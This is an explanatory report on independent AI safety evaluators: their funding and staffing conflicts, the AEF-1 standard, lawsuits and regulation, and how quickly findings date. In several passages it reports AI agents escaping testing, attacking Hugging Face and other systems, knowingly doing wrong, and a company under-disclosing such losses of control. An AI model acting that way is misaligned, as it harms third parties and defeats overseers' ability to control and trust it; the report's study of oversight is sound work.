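The wording of the current ban leaves gaps. It does not mention former employees, who may still own valuable shares. METR also accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. If an Anthropic engineer gave to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, and the fund's managers chose METR, the engineer would not have directed the gift. But the engineer would also have little influence over METR, because the managers decide whether to give again.

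AVERI, which does accept employees' gifts, has a weaker safeguard. It keeps any one donor from providing more than half of its budget, but that does not limit what one company's staff give in total. Ten colleagues who each gave 8% would together provide 80% of the budget. A gift from a junior employee is still less worrying than one from the company, since the employee cannot cut off AVERI's access to models or negotiate what it publishes.

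Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute is much closer to its funders. It takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and claims editorial independence. Such independence can prevent a donor from changing a report before publication, but not from ending its support afterwards. The institute's staff know this when they decide which products to test.

The institute's first study provides little evidence about whether its funding affects its findings, because none of the five therapy apps it tested came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Common Sense Media's critical test of both companies' chatbots was in November 2025, before it launched the institute. If the institute repeated that test and published the results in the same detail, readers could compare the results from before and after the launch.

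### Donors who have invested in AI companies

Coefficient Giving, which funds AVERI and Redwood Research, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, according to the company's May 2021 announcement.

Two other investors in that round have links to METR's funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round and is a major funder of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both the fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters.

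The 2021 announcement does not show who owns shares today. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and links to a Forbes article about a couple who plan to give away a $20 billion Facebook fortune. Such a transfer stops the donor from profiting personally, but a charity that keeps the shares still has more to give away when their price rises.

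A donor's losses on AI shares could be large compared with its grants to watchdogs. If a foundation owned $1 billion of shares in an AI company and a damning report lowered the price by 5%, the foundation would lose $50 million, more than the $36 million Coefficient has given Redwood. This doesn't mean that anyone would tell Redwood to soften a report, since a donor who cared mainly about the share price could stop funding watchdogs. The more realistic danger is that donors favour organisations whose view of the industry resembles their own, and that organisations learn which projects attract grants.

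Coefficient has a procedure for handling staff conflicts of interest, which it published when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Employees who investigate a grant disclose their ties, and the legal team decides what to do about them. According to Open Philanthropy, the remedy can range from telling the people who approve the grant to bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The choice depends partly on how strong the tie is and whether another reviewer is available. This works for an employee with a friend at the applicant organisation, but a foundation cannot handle the ties of the donor who funds it in the same way.

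### People who move between companies and watchdogs

The clearest example of a career conflict comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes, based on METR's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Someone hoping for an offer has a reason not to annoy a future employer. METR's disclosure lets readers discount the findings if they wish, but it did not remove the conflict.

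Other evaluators had worked for a company they later helped to assess. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on evaluations and infrastructure for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

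Some people have held posts in several parts of the field. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

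Past employment does not show which way a person is biased. Former employees may feel loyal or still own shares, but they may also have left because they disagreed with the company. Hedley, for instance, publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

Watchdogs also have a practical reason to hire from the companies. A safety argument may depend on how a company trained its model, and few people outside the industry understand this well. METR competes with the companies for people who do, and their pay has been rising quickly. A rule against hiring anyone with industry experience would remove some conflicts of interest but leave METR more dependent on companies to explain their own evidence. A waiting period before former employees assess their old employer would sacrifice much less expertise, as would a rule that anyone discussing a job with a company steps aside from assessing it.

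To decide which conflicts to disclose, METR staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that METR has to guess what the outsider would think. The test also concerns the staff who work on an assessment, whereas Bak-Coleman's main complaint is about donors and the wider network. Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole field by asking how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the evaluators.

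### Free models and the next invitation

METR uses AI companies' models for free in its engineering and general research as well as its evaluations. It could pay for some of this use with donations. Paying the normal price for every released model would make it easier for METR to answer its critics, though it would lose a subsidy.

Even a well-funded evaluator needs a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or internal records. Each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any point and redact its own non-public information. An evaluator who knows that one withdrawal could remove a quarter of the evidence has a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels, even if no company withdraws or threatens to.

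Dependence on AI companies for access may influence findings more than donors do. If a foundation disliked a report and cut METR's funding the following year, METR could look for the money elsewhere, but only OpenAI can let METR read OpenAI's transcripts. The best documented case of any of these ties influencing an evaluator's work is the Hugging Face report, where METR admitted that concern about future invitations affected its judgement calls.

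### Testing the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard addresses some of these worries and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published the standard in December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

The only reply Bak-Coleman reports to the first post came from people involved in the forum, who pointed out these rules. In a second post, five days after the first, Bak-Coleman argued that the rules were full of loopholes.

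| AEF-1 rule | Bak-Coleman's objection | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators state whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers | Yes, although the general duty to disclose conflicts could cover them |
| The company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor could control the evaluator | Yes, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding |
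| Evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | No specific question would catch shares that an evaluator has given to a sister | Partly, because a careful evaluator would disclose them anyway |

The objection about employment is the strongest. METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, so a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the talks. METR disclosed more than the question required, but a less careful organisation could give the same answer and disclose nothing more.

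Scientific journals already have simple rules on competing interests. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the subject in about a page, and PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. A similar rule in AEF-1 would probably have brought Cunningham's move from OpenAI into the Frontier Risk Report's checklist, where Bak-Coleman found no mention of it. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work.

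A competitor's stake might matter in Goodfire's case. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four organisations for its embedded assessments, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue its assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

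The AI Evaluator Forum has since narrowed this gap. The conditions on ownership and business ties in its September letter cover every frontier company, so they would rule out control by a rival as well as by the host. But the forum cannot force anyone to meet them, and it is unclear whether a minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire would count as ownership.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not address evaluators' hope of future access and that it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. The forum could address the donor problem by requiring evaluators to ask their largest donors about such holdings and publish the answers. Future access is harder to address because every evaluator that wants to return has the same conflict, so disclosing it would tell readers something they could already guess. The conflict would shrink only if the company being evaluated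 could not decide whether the evaluator came back.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has much better evidence on how funding affects findings, because researchers can compare many studies with different sponsors. Bak-Coleman links to a review of this evidence from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. The review's 2017 edition, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers about studies of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two thirds of the industry-sponsored ones would.

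Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the usual measures of quality, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The difference in results may come from decisions that these measures don't cover. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative, choose a convenient outcome to measure or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results.

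If an AI company chooses which model an evaluator tests, for how long and on what question, the evaluator could do honest, careful work and still produce a result that flatters the company. METR has this problem even though it takes no company money, because companies supply much of its evidence.

The medical findings on funding apply most directly to Common Sense Media's institute, since it takes money from companies whose products it might test. They are weaker evidence against METR or Redwood because the Cochrane review compared studies with and without industry sponsors, and did not examine foundations whose donors had invested in the industry. Bak-Coleman's comparison with tobacco has the same limitation. In 2017 the World Health Organization refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World because its money came from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. No AI company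 has that kind of role in METR's budget.

### Why unwelcome findings do not settle the question

METR's defenders can point to three critical reports from 2026: the May review, in which METR faulted Anthropic's evidence; the August account of the Hugging Face attack; and the November review, in which METR doubted that Anthropic was still below its own threshold. An organisation that existed to reassure the public would be unlikely to have published all three.

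Critical reports are evidence of an evaluator's independence only to the extent that a compromised evaluator would be less likely to publish them. The true rates are unknown, but suppose an independent evaluator publishes serious criticism in 80% of cases and a compromised one in 50%. Each critical report then multiplies the odds that the evaluator is independent by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and three reports multiply them by about 4. But a compromised evaluator also needs to look credible, so it might criticise a company almost as often. If its rate were 70%, three critical reports would multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

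It is also hard to say which findings are unwelcome. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This would alarm people worried about losing control of AI, but an investor might see it as a reason to buy. Donors who fear a catastrophe may also welcome evidence of danger, so their influence could make reports more alarming, the opposite of what Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies suggests.

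METR has often criticized Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the overall risk was low. An honest evaluator would write this if the risk was low, but a timid one might write it even if the risk was not. Outsiders would need the underlying evidence to tell the difference, and METR could not publish much of it in November. Outsiders also cannot see any questions METR decided not to ask or any sentences it softened before publication.

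Gyges also objects to METR's role at Anthropic because METR has a small staff and its authority can be revoked. Those objections would remain even if no METR employee had ever worked in the industry and every donor sold their shares. A stricter conflict-of-interest policy would make METR's reports easier to trust, but it would not give METR the power to demand evidence.

Giving the same evidence to several evaluators with different funders and comparing their conclusions would be a better test of bias. Hosting several organisations would help less if they share donors and former colleagues, as many forum members do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement, so the paper overstates its case when it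 argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outsiders the companies select. But companies do still choose who gets access to unreleased models and internal records. If a clearinghouse assigned the evaluators instead, they would have less reason to please the company they were assessing but a new reason to please the clearinghouse.

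## What follows when a watchdog finds a problem

A watchdog cannot fine an AI company, make it hand over documents or stop it from releasing a model, so someone else has to act on the findings it publishes. Companies and journalists can respond within days, but they don't have to. Regulators, courts and legislators can force a change, but they usually take months or years.

The quickest company response came from xAI. About nine days after AI Forensics reported on its chatbot Grok's images of people in underwear or bikinis, Grok was producing far fewer of them. In November, METR questioned whether Anthropic was still below its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, in a filing for an upcoming share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic had good reason to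 be careful about this point. But Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, so the timing does not prove that METR caused it.

Press coverage can lead a company to give an answer it would not otherwise publish. Journalists reported on the Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex within days, and their coverage included OpenAI's admission that it could not definitively measure the disputed ability.

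Legislators can question a company in public, but they do not always get the evidence. Within a month of METR's November assessment, for example, Anthropic had refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted text. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Congress has not yet passed a law regulating frontier AI.

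### The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit

State attorneys general supervise charities, so critics of OpenAI's restructuring had a regulator to complain to. On 9 January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* (2024). It wrote again later that year, citing a lawsuit by Elon Musk as further evidence (*New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*). Other groups also appealed to Bonta, and the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the assets at stake at more than $300 billion.

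California Attorney General Bonta announced the result of his OpenAI investigation on 28 October 2025, more than 21 months after Public Citizen's first letter. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of about a year and a half, which would have begun a few months after that letter. OpenAI made concessions on safety and charitable assets and promised to stay in California.

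Public Citizen may have helped start the investigation, but Bonta had other reasons to act, including Musk's lawsuit and the amount of charitable money involved. In September 2025 the group urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general to reject the restructuring plan, in a letter listed with its *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake* (2025). Both attorneys general let the plan go ahead on conditions.

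### Four nonprofits sue five companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went to court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models. The other plaintiffs are the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups.

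They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- building AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced AI into use when it could cause a catastrophe
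- putting AI into use that breaks into outsiders' computers
- putting AI into use that its makers could lose control of

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning that they interfere with rights the whole community shares.

Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, when it let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna. But an organisation must have spent the resources on its existing mission, and it cannot count the cost of the lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore have a plausible argument that they meet this first requirement.

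The nonprofits will find it harder to justify the remedy. The incidents at the start of their complaint include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Those incidents involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but the order would also bind Google, Meta and SpaceX. As evidence of the larger danger, the nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. His warning shows that Anthropic knows about the risk, but a judge would still have to decide whether a forecast justifies stopping an industry.

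The plaintiffs argue that no other industry may regulate itself while developing products that could kill everyone. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

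The companies also face a lawsuit alleging that they broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Nonprofits can avoid arguing about their own losses by representing people who say a product hurt them. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, filed four such cases against OpenAI with other lawyers on 14 October, on top of a dozen earlier ones. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the court has combined many of the earlier cases into one proceeding. These plaintiffs can point to a specific injury and product, so the court has a much narrower question to decide.

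### California sues OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the attack on Hugging Face four days after the nonprofits did. Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit came 47 days after the subpoena and almost four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

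California also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and kept testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. Watchdogs also compare a company's promises with its conduct, but a state can demand the company's internal records too.

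The investigation has already shown that this power can uncover incidents a company has not made public. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California says OpenAI still has not given it detailed information about all the incidents.

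The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

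OpenAI objects that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes. But California's case is about what OpenAI told the public and how it responded to warnings, so escapes at other companies don't rebut it.

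### Do the lawsuits use watchdogs' findings?

Both complaints open with evidence from sources other than watchdogs. Of the first 15 footnotes in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, ten cite news organisations and the rest cite company documents, a Stanford article and a post by Sam Altman. In the introduction to its complaint, the California Department of Justice relies on OpenAI's admissions, its published promises and a warning from current and former employees.

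METR's investigation may still have influenced California's case. The state's figures for how many agents were on the message board and how many took part in the attack match those in METR's August report. OpenAI published its own report the same day, so the match does not show which report the state's lawyers used.

OpenAI can use METR's work too. Pusateri cited "independent reports", presumably including METR's, as evidence of the company's openness. METR had described agents that knew they were doing wrong and attacked anyway, but OpenAI can now defend itself by pointing out that it let METR investigate.

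Watchdogs therefore seem to have had little direct influence on either complaint. This is understandable, because a company's admission is easier to use in court than an outsider's interpretation of evidence the company has partly redacted. Watchdogs could matter more if the cases reach trial, when both sides will need experts to explain what adequate monitoring would have involved.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

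California's AI safety law, SB 53, played no part in the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that trained a very capable model more efficiently could stay below the computing threshold.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

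Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The public can report incidents too, which gives watchdogs a formal way to submit evidence. But the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

The law's definition of an incident explains the gap. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Politico reported that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law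 it once fought*).

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but probably not the incident in early July when agents took control of OpenAI's own package service, although that was one of the clearest warnings OpenAI had.

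Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog that believes it has found a breach, as the Midas Project does, can send him its evidence and publicise it.

### What the European Commission can now do

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion.

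The Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts, who could include a watchdog's staff, to evaluate a model. A scientific panel can formally alert the Commission to a suspected danger, and businesses that build on a model can file complaints against its provider. An ordinary nonprofit has no equivalent right to complain about these providers, but it can send its findings to the Commission or the panel.

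The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Commission's AI Office had sent them requests for information by mid-October, according to Euronews.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An unreleased research model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If the exemption applies to that model, the Commission would have to base most of its case on something else, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's much smaller part in the attack or OpenAI's general duties to manage risk. The argument against exempting the model is that once it attacks another company over the internet, it is already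 affecting the public, whatever its developer was using it for.

### Should outside assessments have legal force?

A court order may be the fastest way to make outside oversight compulsory. In September, Florida asked the court hearing its lawsuit over ChatGPT to bar OpenAI from developing new models without such oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. An order would bind only OpenAI, which says that rules should apply to the whole industry.

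*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three broader proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a private body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026).

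| Proposal | Main check on companies | Limit or objection |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, with a federal power to block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval at release may come after months of internal use |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government requires them | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
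| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court to block a model |
| Standards Authority | Common standards for testing and incident reports, and certified auditors | No government oversight, and enforcement powers not yet set out |

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to the system for American banks, whose examiners work on site and report to a regulator that can act. A company could not pick friendly evaluators or end their access after a critical report. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim, and insurers might ask for independent assessments before covering a developer. The main practical difficulty is staffing, because the government would need many people with skills that AI companies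 pay very well for, and it might hire them from the watchdogs.

Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Letting evaluators work without a licence would help small organisations start quickly, but it would also let a company hire an undemanding evaluator. Requiring the government to go to court would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but proving danger in court would be slow and difficult, since METR often can't tell how dangerous a model is even with confidential evidence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten, The Next Web reported.

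None of these proposals is law. Those already introduced in Congress will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress controlled by the Democrats takes office, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China.

### A regulator run by the companies

The planned Standards Authority follows a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made in July. Hassabis wanted an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he argued that industry should provide most of the organisation's money, because it could not otherwise attract top specialists and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to start by early 2027 and would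 not have to wait for Congress.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. FINRA's powers come from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

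The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without federal oversight, a company might be able to leave the authority when a decision went against it. The authority would also be more exposed to antitrust claims. Courts have often protected financial self-regulators from such claims because a government agency supervises them.

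Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the biggest companies writing them. Large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than smaller rivals, so even a sensible safety standard could help them keep competitors out. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

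The authority could also create a problem for watchdogs, because it may certify outside auditors. If the companies controlled certification, they could exclude an organisation that had embarrassed them, and customers or insurers might then ignore its reports. The risk would be smaller if people from outside the industry held most of the seats on the board that decides on certification. A shared standard would, however, help evaluators that now negotiate with each company separately.

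### Subpoenas and other pressure

Watchdogs can also become targets of the companies they criticise. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas that year to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, the advocacy group Encode and the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk sought to stop its restructuring.

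Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while Encode was working to get SB 53 passed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and others his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

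OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. That question is reasonable in a lawsuit against Musk and justifies requesting records of his donations, but it is a much weaker reason for requesting messages about a state safety law. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

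Encode refused to hand over the messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to its objection. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Encode and the Midas Project kept speaking publicly, and in February 2026 both disputed OpenAI's account of its safeguards. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a large foundation can spare more easily than a group with a few employees, and nobody can count how many smaller groups decided to avoid the subject.

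Private enforcement also faces a broader legal challenge. Many American laws let private groups sue when the government does not act. xAI and right-leaning legal activists, with support from the Trump administration, argue that the Constitution leaves enforcement decisions to the president and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofits' November lawsuit rests on California law, so a ruling about federal statutes would not directly affect it. But such a ruling could stop Congress from giving watchdogs the right to enforce a future AI law.

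## Comparing the speed of oversight with the speed of development

Courts, regulators and companies can make good use of a watchdog's findings only while those findings still describe the AI in use. Whether watchdogs keep pace therefore depends on how old their findings are when they publish them, what share of models and companies they examine, and whether their capacity grows as fast as their workload. All three can be roughly quantified.

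### How far AI moves on before a finding appears

Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every d months, and a watchdog publishes m months after the date of its evidence. In the meantime, the time horizon grows by a factor of

2^(m/d)

If m equals d, models can handle tasks twice as long by the time anyone reads the finding. The obvious choice for d is the recent doubling time of four months given by Newsroom America. Using METR's long-run figure of about six and a half months gives a more cautious answer.

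METR's review of what Anthropic had written about automated research appeared on 5 November and concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days (3.7 months) earlier. If the length of tasks the best models could complete kept doubling every four months, the best models when the review appeared could complete tasks about 1.9 times as long as the reviewed models could (2^(3.7/4) ≈ 1.9).

| METR publication in 2026 | Date of evidence | Published | Days | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 6.5 months |
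|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February | 12 March | 29 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Hugging Face investigation | 13 July | 26 August | 44 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 March | 19 May | 64 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Review of Anthropic's August report, misalignment | 15 July | 20 October | 97 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Review of Anthropic's August report, automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 113 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

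Anthropic, not METR, was responsible for about 30 of the 113 days between the cut-off date and the finished report. Mowshowitz said such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

On the same day in November, METR also published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Its staff had gathered evidence until 29 October, so the newest material was a week old. Evaluators inside a company can keep collecting evidence while they write, but reviewers of a finished document are limited by its cut-off date. News coverage adds almost no delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, came out the day METR published.

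The formula assumes smooth growth, but models improve in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a time horizon about 2.5 times as long. The formula would have predicted 1.5 times as long. A finding can stay current for months if no better model appears.

Doubling the time horizon does not necessarily double the danger either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has even steps like those on a thermometer, so nobody can say how much better a model has become in general. One doubling might make little difference to safety, while the next might let an agent hide from its developer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A finding about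 a model's strategic judgement may therefore stay accurate for longer than one about its coding.

Some findings stay accurate much longer than others. METR's account of why agents attacked Hugging Face will still be true in five years, but a description of a company's monitoring software could be wrong the day after an update.

If AI development speeds up, the same delay leaves a watchdog further behind. Halving d squares the growth factor, so the factor for the 113-day review would rise from 1.9 to 3.6. The watchdog would have to publish in half the time to keep it at 1.9.

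### Which models and companies get examined

METR's time-horizons page, last updated on 8 May, names eight models released in 2026, all American. METR had given time horizons to five of them: Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had not done so for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

That makes 63%, but METR's true share was probably lower, because the page lists only "some" of the recent models that lack a time horizon. Other evaluators may have tested the three that METR missed, so the share with any outside evaluation could be higher. METR has since evaluated at least five more models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of those checks lasted only ten business days, but a count like this gives them the same weight as a full set of tests.

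The most recent Chinese model on METR's page was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. METR added none between January and May. If Chinese developers had released eight models in those months, the combined share would fall to 5 of 16, or 31%.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and test the model, so lack of access can't explain this gap. But METR still has to find a hosting service that runs the model correctly and, because METR's test tasks are private, keeps no data. It also prioritizes evaluations that someone will use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. And once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, so testing the original may reveal little about the versions in use.

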